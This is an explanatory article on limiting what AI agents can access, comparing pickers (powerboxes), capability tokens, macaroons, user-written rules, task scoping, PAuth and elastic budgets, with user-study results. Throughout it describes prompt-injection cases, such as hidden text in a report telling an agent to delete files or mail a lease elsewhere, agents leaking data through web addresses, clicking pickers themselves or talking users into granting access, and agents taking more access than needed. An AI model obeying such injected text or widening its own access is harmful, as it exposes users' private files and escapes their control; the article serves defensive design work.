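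Claude's connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for linking agents to tools. The agent's app, called the client, connects to a tool through a program called a server. Two features of the protocol look as if they might provide a powerbox.

The first, called roots, lets a server request a list of folders from the client. The client replies with addresses such as `file:///home/anna/taxes` and can notify the server when the list changes. Under the 2025 versions of the protocol, servers should respect these boundaries, but the protocol can't enforce this because a server is a separate program that opens files with its own permissions.

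This matters most for servers on the user's own computer. Anthropic's safety guide notes that these run with the same permissions as any other program there. A server given only the tax folder as a root could still read the photos. To prevent this, the user would have to run the server in a sandbox that contained only the tax folder.

Elicitation, added to the protocol in June 2025, lets a server request information from the user during a task. The server sends a message and a description of the fields it needs. The client displays them as a form, which the user can fill in, decline or cancel. The fields can hold text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list.

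A server could use such a form to ask which file to work on, but it would receive only a name and would need its own access to open the file, as `cp` does. A file picker would also have to return a handle, and these forms have no field for one. A version from November 2025 added a second kind of request, which sends the user to a web page. That page could contain a picker like Google's, where selecting a file does grant access, but the service behind the page would grant it, not the protocol.

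### Controls in the operating system

An operating system can enforce a limit even if the agent's app has a flaw. Cowork already uses this protection for tasks that still run on the user's computer. Claude's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that macOS or Windows keeps separate from the rest of the system. The file tools run outside the virtual machine and depend on the app's checks.

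On macOS, users can go to System Settings to withdraw their consent for an app to open files in places like Documents and Desktop. The setting applies to the whole app, so users can't end access for one task and keep it for another. Withdrawing consent may also leave the app with access to a folder the user picked in an Open dialog, because the selection granted that access separately.

In late 2025, Microsoft began testing a design similar to Polaris for agents on Windows. An agent works in its own session under a separate Windows account, and the preview gave it access to standard folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures. Windows can then distinguish the agent from its user, which it can't do when an agent runs as an ordinary desktop program. But a grant for Documents still gives an agent access to far more than it needs if its task involves only a folder of receipts.

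An agent's Android app needs the same permissions as any other app and can use the same photo and contact pickers. But when an agent works through a list of tasks overnight, nobody is there to select anything, so the agent depends on access it received earlier.

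## Proposals for handing agents chosen files, contacts and accounts

Several groups have proposed giving an agent only the files or contacts its user selects for a task. In the simplest version, which already works, an agent runs in a browser and the user picks one folder for it. Narrower designs, which would let an agent read only a single file or send only a single message, are mostly still proposals.

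### The capOS picker

capOS is a research operating system in which programs have no ambient authority. The designers of the capOS picker think Google Drive had the right idea in letting an app have only the files its user picks. But they consider it a workaround, because Drive's underlying interface can also give an app the whole account. A capOS program would have nothing broader to fall back on. It could request one file, several files or a directory, either read-only or with permission to write.

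A read-only file in capOS would be an object with no write method, so the program could not write to it. However, the program chooses which kind of access to request, and a careless developer could request write access every time. Sandstorm handles this better by letting the user choose between a read-only and a full version of the same object.

A program that shares a file would set a role, such as reader, and an expiry time. It would get back a handle to pass on and a revoker to end the access early. The designers acknowledge one advantage of Drive, which is that a file's owner can reduce anyone's access at any time. capOS could do this only for handles that someone had shared through a revoker.

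capOS has not implemented the picker, which is the last of four planned stages, after private storage for each program, read-only files and revocable sharing. The picker also needs a trusted path to the user, and capOS has no shared graphical display that prevents programs from imitating the system's own windows. The first picker may therefore be a text menu in the system's shell.

A separate capOS proposal for agents would run the language model in its own process, with no capabilities for the user's session or any tools. To open a file, the model would output a structured tool call, and an ordinary program called the runner would decide whether to carry it out. Each tool would have one of four modes: run automatically, ask the user, require the user to sign in again, or never run. Reading files would normally be automatic, which is reasonable if the runner holds two files the user picked,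 but much less so if it holds the user's whole drive.

For longer tasks, capOS would give each agent a workspace with read-only source files, temporary storage and an outbox for results. The designers wanted to avoid a weakness of OpenClaw, where the workspace is only the folder in which tools start. If the user turns off OpenClaw's sandbox, a tool can open files elsewhere by their full paths. capOS would have no such paths. In the first planned demonstration, an agent would run one read-only tool automatically, wait for approval before using a tool that changes something, and shut down without keeping any access.

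Kris Kowal proposed a similar plan for Endo, another capability project, in *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*. The agent could request capabilities from its user and save the ones it received, which would give it a powerbox for obtaining resources. The model would also write code, and Endo would show the user a request before running any of it, but most people find reviewing code much harder than picking a file.

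### Browser agents with one folder

In January 2026, Paul Kinlan, who had worked on Web Intents 15 years earlier, published a post on whether a browser could safely run an agent on someone's files. His approach uses existing browser features to control which files an agent can open, which addresses it can contact and what code it can run. Kinlan built a working example and published its source code.

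In Kinlan's *Co-do*, the user picks a folder in Chrome's picker and chooses a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or OpenRouter. The model can then use 20 tools to work with files, such as by searching, editing or renaming them, and the browser confines these tools to the selected folder. The user can set each tool to run always, never or only after asking. By default, Co-do asks before running tools that destroy data.

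Co-do also restricts where its page can send data, which Polaris did not. Each time the page loads, the server sends a list of the addresses the browser will let the page contact, and the only AI service on the list is the one the user chose. Programs that process files, for example to convert a video, run in separate workers with no network access. By default, each has 32 megabytes of memory and 30 seconds to finish. The AI company still receives whatever the model reads. Co-do reduces this a little by sending the model only a summary when a tool's output exceeds 2 kilobytes, but the model also has a tool for reading a file's contents.

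The browser restricts Co-do to one folder, while Co-do's own code enforces the settings for each tool. A bug in Co-do could therefore let the model delete a file in that folder without asking, but not open a file outside it. Co-do also stores the folder's handle so that the user can return to the folder later, which brings the problems of lasting access to a whole folder.

BrowserOS, a browser with a built-in agent, also gives its agent access to a folder through seven tools. One of them runs shell commands, and the agent can browse the web in the same session. This is convenient for someone who wants a report drawn from several websites, but an agent that can both read a private file and open any web page can send the file's contents to a website.

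In the Hacker News discussion *The browser is the sandbox* (2026), posted by enos_feedler, some readers objected that Kinlan's approach worked only in Chrome and related browsers. Another argued that operating systems should confine programs so that browsers don't have to. That would protect more programs, but people can use a browser's picker without waiting for a new operating system.

### Tokens that cover one task

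Many agents reach files and accounts through servers on other computers, where a local picker can't enforce limits on access. The security company Semgrep proposed a capability system for such servers in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). An agent connected to servers for files, email, a database and a shell can normally use all four at once, so an instruction hidden in an email can trigger a shell command. Semgrep proposed extending Agent2Agent, a standard protocol for messages between agents, so that an agent requests a separate token for each task.

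1. The file server lists the kinds of access it can grant.
2. The agent requests one of them for a stated purpose, such as summarizing quarterly reports. It specifies a folder, the operations it needs and an expiry time.
3. The server issues a token for whatever the request, the server's own limits and the user's policy all permit.
4. The agent includes the token's identifier in every tool call.
5. The server rejects any call that the token doesn't cover.

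In Semgrep's example, an agent gets five minutes of read access to a folder of reports. One report contains an instruction to delete all files. The agent tries to obey, but the server refuses because the agent's token doesn't permit deletion.

This is a capability system but not yet a powerbox, because the agent writes the request. If the agent requests every file on the server, a person has to notice that this is too much, or a policy has to flag it. The stated purpose could help someone decide, but the agent writes that too. A picker could replace the second step without changing the rest of the protocol.

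Semgrep suggested introducing the system in three phases. Servers would first advertise their grants, then accept tokens, and finally require them. During the second phase, a call without a token would still run with the agent's general access. An agent under an attacker's control could leave out the token, so users would get little protection until servers required it. Semgrep opened a discussion with the protocol's developers in January 2026.

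A token for a folder also requires the agent to name the file it wants with a string. Karp (2026), in *String processing errors*, started a discussion among capability researchers about why this is dangerous. Suppose an agent has access to everything in `/data` and requests `/data/../etc/passwd`. The path starts with `/data`, but the ".." leads out of that folder to the system's password file. Karp, who had worked on Polaris, argued that a grant covering many files is not a capability, because it doesn't identify one resource.

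Karp proposed that access to a folder should only let its holder request capabilities for individual files in it. The folder's owner would keep a table matching names to capabilities. A request for `../etc/passwd` would fail because the table would list only names such as `foo.txt`. Richard Gibson objected that the owner's code would still need to understand "..", but a table that matches names exactly would treat `../etc/passwd` as a name with no entry. Matt Rice raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that people who share the table itself recreate much of what makes file systems easy to misuse. Letting the user pick individual files avoids the problem because the agent never has to supply a path.

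Karp also edits the *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. It is a very early draft whose abstract is still a placeholder. It sets requirements instead of choosing a design, and starts from a list by Marc Stiegler, lead author of the Polaris paper. People should be able to pass on access without delay, pass on only part of it, let the recipient pass it on again, combine access from several sources, revoke it, and know who is responsible for its use. This should also work between organizations that don't trust each other.

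Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents can keep secrets, because nobody knows whether a clever enough prompt will get an agent to reveal its key. This is a serious problem for any token that works for whoever holds it. Karp suggests that a separate program without any AI keep the secrets and use them on the agent's behalf, which the draft lists as an idea to test. The capOS runner would do the same job.

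### Sending two files to one contact

The following example combines parts of these proposals. No product works this way, and the numbers are illustrative. A tenant has 40,000 files in an online drive and 2,500 contacts. She wants an agent to send her lease and an inspection report to her lawyer, with a short summary of both.

1. The tenant describes the task. The agent starts without access to her drive, her contacts or her mailbox.
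2. The agent requests two files to read and one person to write to. Like an app requesting a calendar in Sandstorm, it doesn't say which ones, but it can add a label such as "lease and inspection report".
3. A trusted component displays a picker for the files and another for the contact. The tenant selects two files and her lawyer.
4. The component creates three handles and gives them to the runner. The model sees only the labels "lease", "report" and "lawyer".
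5. The model reads the two files through the runner and writes the summary.
6. The model proposes a message to "lawyer" with both files attached. The runner passes this to the mail service together with the mail handle.
7. The mail service takes the address from the handle, sends the message and marks the handle as used.

Each file handle refers to a forwarder whose only method passes on read requests. It stops working after an hour, or earlier if the tenant ends the task. Like Yee's, the mail handle works for a single address. It also expires after an hour, allows only one message, and accepts only the two chosen files as attachments.

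Limiting the agent to one message is harder than making a file read-only. A token marked "one message" can't enforce that limit by itself, because an agent could present copies of it to two mail servers at once. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, addresses this problem for spending limits. In its design, all servers share a lasting record of how much of a grant remains. A server reserves part of the grant in this record before acting and confirms the use afterwards.

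The same method would work for the tenant's message. If the connection fails partway, the server may be unable to determine whether the message went out. Under the draft's rules, the server could not then safely make the handle usable again. The tenant would have to check with her lawyer and perhaps pick him again, which is better than letting the agent send the message twice.

The table compares the three handles with full access to the same accounts.

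| What the agent can do | Full access to drive, contacts and mail | Three handles |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | 40,000 | 2 |
| Change or delete files | 40,000 | 0 |
| Look up contacts | 2,500 | 0 |
| Choose the recipient | Any address in the world | No, only the lawyer |
| Send messages | As many as the mail service allows | 1 |
| Keep access | Until the tenant disconnects the accounts | At most an hour |

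With full access, the agent could send one file to one contact in 40,000 × 2,500, or 100 million, ways, most of which would be mistakes. The handles reduce that number to two. The risk doesn't necessarily fall by the same factor of 50 million, because most of the 40,000 files may be harmless and the lease could be among the most private. The comparison also assumes that the agent has no other way to send data, such as a web browser.

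Today's online services can't issue these handles. Google's `drive.file` scope could limit the agent to the two files but would also let it change them, and `gmail.send` would let it send email to anyone. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, notes that only the service that issues an OAuth token can narrow it, so an app can't narrow these permissions itself. Building this system now would therefore require a go-between that held broad tokens for the tenant's accounts and enforced the narrower limits. A flaw in the go-between could expose both accounts, just as a flaw in CapDesk could expose all of a user's files.

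### Giving a sub-agent less access

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. Suppose the inspection report is in Portuguese and the tenant's agent uses a sub-agent to translate it. The sub-agent needs to read the report for perhaps ten minutes, but it doesn't need the lease or the mail handle. The agent can create a weaker handle from its own without asking the tenant again, because the new handle allows nothing the tenant hasn't already granted.

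Semgrep's proposal includes a call for this. In its example, an agent that can read a folder of reports until 13:00 gives a sub-agent access to one file until 12:30. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev and colleagues from Google DeepMind suggest similar tokens, which might give read-only access to one Google Drive folder. Each agent in a chain could add further limits before passing the token on. They present this only as an illustration of what agent protocols could include.

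Many of these designs use macaroons, tokens that Google researchers introduced in 2014. A macaroon carries a list of conditions and an authentication code. To add a condition, its holder computes a new code from the old one:

`new code = HMAC(old code, new condition)`

The holder then passes on the longer list and the new code, but not the old one. The recipient can add more conditions in the same way. Removing a condition would require the old code, which nobody can work out from the new one. When an agent uses the macaroon, the service that issued it starts from its own secret key, recomputes the codes in order and checks every condition. Agents don't have to contact the service to narrow a token, as they normally would with OAuth.

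Checking a macaroon requires the secret key, so macaroons suit agents within one organization. Biscuits, a related kind of token, use public-key signatures that anyone can check. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for groups of agents, uses macaroons anyway because biscuits are larger and slower to process, which matters when agents exchange many small messages.

Tokens can also be stolen. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), each token names the agent it is for, and a service can require that agent to prove its identity. A thief then needs the agent's secret key as well as the token. But an agent that can be talked into revealing a token can presumably be talked into revealing its key too, so the key is safer if the runner holds it.

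If text in the inspection report takes control of the translator, the translator's narrower access still keeps it from reading the lease or writing to the lawyer. But it can return a false translation, or one that contains instructions for the first agent, and the first agent may believe the translation or follow the instructions.

Designers might also want to forbid agents from passing on their access. Bucci and colleagues consider such bans harmful because they are easy to evade. An agent could share its secret, which may unlock far more than the one file, or read the file and relay its contents. In both cases, the records would show only the first agent. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of Endo's Familiar project recommended assuming that all agents share every capability they receive.

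This assumption is pessimistic but useful for checking a design. If one sub-agent can read the lease and another can browse the web, the lease can reach the web whenever the two can exchange messages. In capOS, messages between agents could include requests for access but never a capability. That would stop the second sub-agent from opening the lease, but not from receiving its text. *AgentCap* (2026), another token system, refuses to issue a token that would create a forbidden combination with others from the same session. To detect a forbidden combination split between two sub-agents, it would have to count their tokens together.

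Passing access along a chain can preserve a record of who gave what to whom. Bucci and colleagues describe a chain from Alice to Bob, Carol and Dave, in which each person can revoke what they passed on and knows whom to hold responsible. Accountability works less well for agents because nobody can punish a program that ran for a few seconds, and the record may lead back to a user whose request was innocent.

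### When the user doesn't know which file to pick

People often turn to an agent because they can't find something. The tenant may have 30 inspection reports with names like `scan_0417.pdf`, and if she has to pick the right one, she does the hardest part of the task herself. It may also be unclear in advance what the agent needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent can choose among several plans that require different resources. The least authority for a task therefore depends on a decision the agent hasn't made yet.

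The best answer is to put the search inside the picker. The agent supplies search terms, and the picker shows the matching files only to the tenant. She will probably recognize the first page even if she doesn't remember the filename. The agent could choose terms that bring up her passport instead, but she would still have to select it from a list.

Some searches need a model to read the files. Finding the report that mentions a broken boiler, for example, may mean reading thousands of scanned pages. A separate search agent could have read-only access to all 40,000 files, but no network connection and no way to send messages. Its only output would be a list of files for the picker. Hidden text in a file could move that file up the list, but the tenant would see the list before the main agent received anything. If the search agent's model ran on an AI company's servers, the company would still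 receive the contents of every file it read.

In the capOS design, agents may search for themselves, but a search returns short excerpts by default instead of whole private files. Letting agents search is more convenient than having the user choose each file, but less safe, since an agent could piece together a document from many excerpts. Limiting the number of searches would help.

None of this suits a question like how much the tenant spent on repairs in ten years, because the answer may depend on hundreds of receipts. She would have to give the agent a whole folder, which Anthropic and others already allow, including any files the agent doesn't need. Search inside the picker helps when a person can recognize the right file, even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

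### When the agent can click for the user

An agent that operates the screen could click through a picker and grant itself access. The same problem arises if the agent runs inside the web page that displays the picker.

The picker must therefore accept input only from the user, through a trusted path of the kind Roesner and colleagues designed. Software that operates the screen would need a separate input channel, so that the system could block its input to pickers. It might be easier to run the agent in a virtual machine or a remote browser and display the picker on the user's own screen, where the agent can't click.

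In the capOS design for agents in web pages, a click alone does not count as consent to change or destroy something, because code in the page could produce the click. The server sends a fresh request that is valid only for one tool, with specific arguments, at that point in the conversation. For risky actions, the user has to sign in again, perhaps with a physical security key, which an agent could not touch.

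Requiring a security key for every file would soon annoy people, though, and some would go back to sharing whole folders. It makes more sense to require a key for a mailbox or a bank account, and for ordinary files to check only that input comes from real hardware. The hardware check would also exclude people who operate their computers through software, such as voice control, so the system would have to recognize those tools separately. An agent that imitated one of them could then get past the check.

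The agent can also persuade the user to pick something. If it asks a tenant for her passport "to confirm the lease" and she selects the file, she has genuinely chosen it, and the agent gets access. The picker should show which agent will receive the file and label the explanation as the agent's, not the system's, though the tenant may still believe it.

### When a chosen file contains hostile instructions

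A file can be unsafe even if the user picked it. The inspection report came from someone else and might contain hidden instructions to send the lease to a different address. Because models read instructions and data as the same kind of text, the agent might obey.

In the example, it would fail because the mail handle has no place to enter an address, so the agent can only send to "lawyer". AgentCap reaches a similar result without a picker by checking seven conditions before it issues a token, including whether important details of the action came from an acceptable source. It can allow a payment the user requested but reject a recipient that came from a document. A picker offers a simpler guarantee because the user chooses the recipient directly, and nobody has to trace where the model found it.

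This protection limits where the message goes, but not what it contains. The hidden text could still make the agent leave the worst defects out of the summary, or tell the lawyer that the tenant wants to drop her complaint. The tenant could read the message before the agent sends it. This adds only one prompt, and people are more likely to read a letter to their lawyer than the tenth request to open a file.

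An agent with web access could also leak the lease by opening a web address that contains a sentence from it, which would send the sentence to whoever runs that website. To prevent this, the agent must be able to send data only where its task requires. Sandstorm supports this by requiring a separate grant for internet access, and Co-do's list of permitted addresses comes close. But if the tenant also wants the agent to look up rental law online, the agent needs both the lease and the web, and choosing its files doesn't stop it from sending their contents to a website.

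### When nobody is there to choose

Some agents work for hours or run every week, and one may turn out to need another document while its user is asleep. If it has to wait for her, she loses much of the benefit of running it overnight.

A user could pick what the agent needs before she goes to bed, but only if she knows what that will be. Otherwise, the agent can set its request aside and continue with the rest of the task. In the capOS design, a task can have the status "needs approval", and a request for more access stays attached to the task until someone answers. The delay is fine for a summary due on Friday, but a bill due at midnight could be paid late.

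For recurring tasks, the user can grant access in advance, with limits. The IETF draft gives the example of an agent that buys supplies within a total budget and before an expiry date, without a person approving each purchase. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed system for running agents, allows an action only if the agent's own capabilities, the system's settings, any ceiling on the task's authority and the remaining budget all permit it.

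The tenant could use a limited grant of this kind to send her lawyer a weekly update for 12 weeks. The mail handle would allow one message a week to the lawyer's address. She could also create a folder called "For my lawyer" and let the agent read it. Saving a file there would count as choosing it for the lawyer, even though no picker appeared. She would have to remember what the folder was for, because a file she put there for another reason might go out with Friday's update.

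These grants don't help with resources that nobody could have foreseen. For those, a program could guess what the user would allow. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports predicting people's decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. About one guess in seven was therefore wrong, which is too many for private files.

Bucci and colleagues use the term "authority creep" for what may happen if users have to approve everything instead. A cautious user starts by giving an agent very little, but after approving many requests begins to click "OK" without thinking, and finally grants broad access to stop the questions. Expiry dates on grants can slow this down, but only if the user has to choose the files and people again to renew them. If the tenant can extend everything with one click after 12 weeks, she may go on sending documents to a lawyer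 she no longer employs.

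## Other ways to decide what an agent may use, and how they compare

A picker works best when a task needs a few files or people and the user is there to choose them. For other tasks, researchers have proposed letting a model predict the user's answer, having the user write rules in advance, inferring the necessary access from the task description, or letting an agent obtain more access in limited steps. All of these can save the user some decisions, but in most of them a model or a broad rule determines which resource the agent gets.

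### Predicting what the user would allow

Wu and colleagues reported 85.1 percent accuracy in predicting permissions, based on survey answers rather than an agent in use. They recruited 205 people in the United States and discarded two invalid responses. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data to test how well language models simulate people's privacy choices, participants imagined training a personal assistant in 2049. Each participant answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could share with tools such as a travel service or a bank. They could choose "always" or "never", or answer for that occasion only.

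In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data it didn't need. Participants shared this data 78.2 percent of the time when they believed it was necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they recognized it wasn't.

The prediction system combines collaborative filtering with a language model. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use for recommendations, predicts a user's decisions from those of people who decided similarly in the past. The language model receives the most reliable of these predictions, along with the user's earlier decisions, age, education and attitude to privacy. It then predicts the user's answer and outputs a confidence level.

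Wu and colleagues tested the system on 7,563 "always" and "never" answers. Granting every request would have matched about 69 percent of these answers. The predictor matched only 66.9 percent when it had no earlier decisions from the user, and 77.7 percent when it had the user's answers to one to four earlier questions. Even the full system granted 15.2 percent of the requests that users would have refused.

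If the system decides only when it is very confident, its accuracy rises to 94.4 percent, but it decides only 25.9 percent of requests and leaves the rest to the user. Prediction is hardest for some of the most sensitive data. Participants mostly agreed about sharing their music history but disagreed sharply about account credentials and driver's license numbers. One participant's choices varied so much between subjects that the system was right about them only 49 percent of the time.

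More fundamentally, the system learns what people agree to, which may be more than the task needs. Participants often shared too much, so a system that predicted their answers perfectly would too. The accuracy figures also don't account for an attacker who keeps requesting different kinds of data until the system grants one.

### Rules written by the user

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, described a system in which users state exactly which resources an agent may use. Each application arranges its resources as a tree. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days, so a user can grant access at any of these levels. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action:

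`Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)`, read

Suppose an agent with this permission tries to read the events for October 15 and 16. AC4A checks the request in these steps.

1. The application works out which permissions the request needs.
2. AC4A subtracts what each existing permission covers. The application supplies the function for this, which takes `Need` and `Have` and returns `Remaining`.
3. If nothing remains, AC4A allows the request. Here October 16 remains, so AC4A refuses.

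A prompt could then cover October 16 alone instead of the whole calendar. AC4A checks each action separately, so permission to read a day doesn't let the agent delete that day's events. This matters if someone asks an agent to find time for a meeting and it tries to cancel another one to make room.

The same permissions apply to parts of web pages, which could limit an agent in a signed-in browser. Rules can also cover things that are awkward to select in a picker, such as the last five transactions on every credit card. But users have to trust each application to describe its resources correctly, and one resource can still reveal information about another. An agent allowed to read only this week's calendar could learn about next week from an event marked "weekly".

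Writing such rules by hand takes effort, so AC4A also lets a language model draft them for the user to edit. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. These examples show that AC4A can enforce detailed rules, but they don't show whether ordinary people would write good ones.

A controlled experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no professional background in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

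One group of participants approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model had reviewed and found doubtful. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model review | Own rules |
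|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between them and the model review group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

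Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until a prompt appeared, and when the prompts came, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Setting "never" for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and no required ones, but only 10 of 35 participants did so.

In the second group, the model correctly passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants for approval, but they still approved 46 percent of them. Some may have wanted the result, since an extra call to the airport to confirm a flight can be useful. It is harder to explain why 43 percent let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require.

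The experiment shows that many people approve things they never requested, even when the prompt describes them in plain language. It can't show that writing rules made people less careful, because the three designs differed in several ways. The simulation involved no real money or data, and Yan assigned all the later recruits to the rules group, although the result was similar among earlier recruits.

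One advantage of rules about consequences over settings for individual tools is that the user doesn't have to find every tool that could reach a private document. But something must sort the tools by consequence. Yan built a system that does this with a language model and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The system let through 14 percent of the tools that these rules should have blocked.

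### Access based on the task

A rule written months ago is a poor guide to what the user wants today. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action matched their request, as well as whether the agent was allowed to take it. Two other proposals therefore start from the task description.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a small language model that reads a task and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks from an invented company with six departments and tested it on another 100. Each permission was worth one to three points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 scored 31.

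Limiting agents to their department's permissions cut this score by 27.9 percent on average. Adding the model raised the reduction to 84.4 percent, which left about 5 of the 31 points. However, the score also falls when the model withholds permissions that a task needs, which happened in 21 percent of the tests. Noyan had decided in advance that anything above 10 percent would be too high for real use. In its standard configuration, the model also gave 23 percent of tasks at least one permission they didn't need.

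Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, withheld a needed permission in only 11 percent of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent. A third safeguard, which banned dangerous combinations of permissions, added no measurable benefit while the small model was working.

Even a perfect prediction here would leave the agent with broad access, because a permission such as "read a database" doesn't specify which records. Noyan also acknowledges that the model will grant too much if an attacker has altered the task description. In a trial calculation, Noyan replaced the model's prediction about external email with a fixed list. This made the predictions more precise and reduced the share of tasks missing a permission from 21 to 18 percent.

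Enforcing a correct scope seems easier than deciding what the scope should be. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers wrote the permitted actions and resources for each task themselves, and a service checked the agent's calls against them. A version that also tied the agent's token to a secret key passed all eight planned tests, including one in which a thief had the token but not the key.

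### PAuth: checking each call against the task

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proposed a much more exact method called PAuth. They argue that even a strict general rule can allow more than a particular task requires. If a rule caps payments at $500 and the user asks an agent to pay $100, the agent shouldn't be able to pay $499.

Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, but only if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth works as follows.

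1. The user reads and signs the task, so the agent can't change it. Citi and Chase each receive the signed text.
2. A language model at each company translates the task into simple code. Ordinary software then works out which calls that company should expect.
3. The agent requests the balance. Citi returns $1,200, along with a signed record of where the number came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and includes Citi's record.
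5. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, and divides it by four. Since the result is $300 and the recipient is correct, the payment goes through.

If text on a web page leads the agent to pay $301 or to pay someone else, the call no longer matches and Chase prompts the user. The models that translate the task receive no web content, so the text can't influence them.

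Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them. When the tasks were fully specified, all 100 ran without a prompt, and PAuth stopped all 634 calls. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without a prompt. The other 29 left something open, such as which Slack channels a new colleague needed. Translating a task cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038, depending on the model.

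These results are excellent, but the tasks favored PAuth because the team had rewritten the vague ones. Also, when PAuth "stopped" a call, it prompted the user, who could still approve it. Yan's participants approved many unrequested actions when prompted. PAuth's prompts would be rarer and show the exact amount and recipient, which might make people more careful, but the team didn't test this.

PAuth is weakest when a task refers to something indirectly. A tenant who writes "send my lease to my lawyer" has named neither a file nor an address. The agent can look these up, add them to the task and highlight them for her to confirm. If hostile text in her contacts has led the agent to the wrong address, she has to notice the mistake before signing the task. PAuth also shows the full task to every service involved.

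High-security websites would have to add PAuth themselves. A trusted go-between could do the checking for other websites, as with the three handles for the tenant's lawyer.

### Access that widens in steps

Long tasks can change as an agent works on them, so a scope set at the start may not fit later. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a programming assistant connected to GitHub. With an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarizing one project's open issues takes only two read-only tools in one repository, but the next task may require changing code.

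Under this proposal, an agent starts with a small amount of access and can obtain more for a limited time, within outer limits set by its owner. Extra access uses up a budget that refills gradually. Each kind of access has a weight, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The program that plans the agent's actions has access to these weights and can choose a method that uses less of the budget or give up access early. A separate component issues the access and enforces the budget, because an attacker may control the agent.

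Costs also rise as an agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. The cost multiplier is

`1 / (1 − share of the combination already present)`

The multiplier for an access is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses any access that would make all three present. It also records what the agent had access to earlier in the session, because an agent that has read a private file may still have the contents after its access ends.

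An attacker could make the agent obtain unnecessary access without prompting the owner, but only within the owner's limits and until the budget ran out. The owner would then receive a combined request, and might raise the agent's basic allowance if it kept needing more. That could bring back authority creep, since an agent that regularly wasted its budget would appear to need a larger one.

Parkinson and colleagues present the design as an idea to test and report no experiment. They cite a study of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more access than necessary over 30 percent of the time. Showing agents how much of their budget each tool would use might change this, but an agent has no reason to save its budget unless its designers give it one. The proposal's limits on combined access do address a gap in existing work. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in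 *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found that such limits and enforcement during a task were the main unsolved problems.

### Comparing the methods with a powerbox

The table compares how the methods would work if their software enforced them correctly.

| Method | Who names the resource | The user's decisions | If the choice or guess is wrong | Can text the agent reads widen its access? |
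|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerbox | The user | One for each selection | The agent gets a wrong item or lacks the right one | Only if it persuades the user to select more |
| Prediction | The agent or a tool, in its request | Some early answers, then the uncertain cases | The agent gets data the user would have refused, or lacks data it needs | Yes, if the system grants a request the text caused |
| User's rules | The user names a group, and the agent chooses within it | A few rules, plus any prompts | A broad rule can expose many items | It can't change the rules, but it can misuse what they allow |
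| Noyan's task scoping | A model chooses kinds of access | None, unless something is missing | The task stops, or the agent has too much access | Yes, if it gets into the task description |
| PAuth | The user, if the task is specific | One signature, plus any prompts | Usually an extra prompt | Only if the user approves a value or call it influenced |
| Elastic access | The agent, within set limits | Setting the limits, then occasional requests | The agent has unnecessary access for a while | Yes, up to the limits |

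Readers can't rank these methods by their published percentages, because Wu and colleagues counted matching answers, Noyan counted risk points removed, and PAuth measured how often tasks and altered calls led to a prompt.

Researchers have compared some of these methods directly. Yan compared users' own rules with model review and with approving each action, and Noyan compared task scoping with limits based on departments. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of managing an agent's permissions in three scenarios. In these tests, user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the user's effort, but no design was best everywhere. Three programs simulated the users, so the results depend on how well these programs imitate tired or careless people. According to Yan, one *Janus* design turned a single decision into a broader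 rule that did not always suit later cases.

None of these experiments had people choose files or contacts in a picker, and Michael and Roesner's survey has no category for that method. The case for a powerbox over the other methods therefore rests on argument. Part of that argument is strong without a user study, because an agent with a handle for only one file can't open another, whatever text it reads. Only an experiment can show how often people select the wrong file, or select one because an agent misled them.

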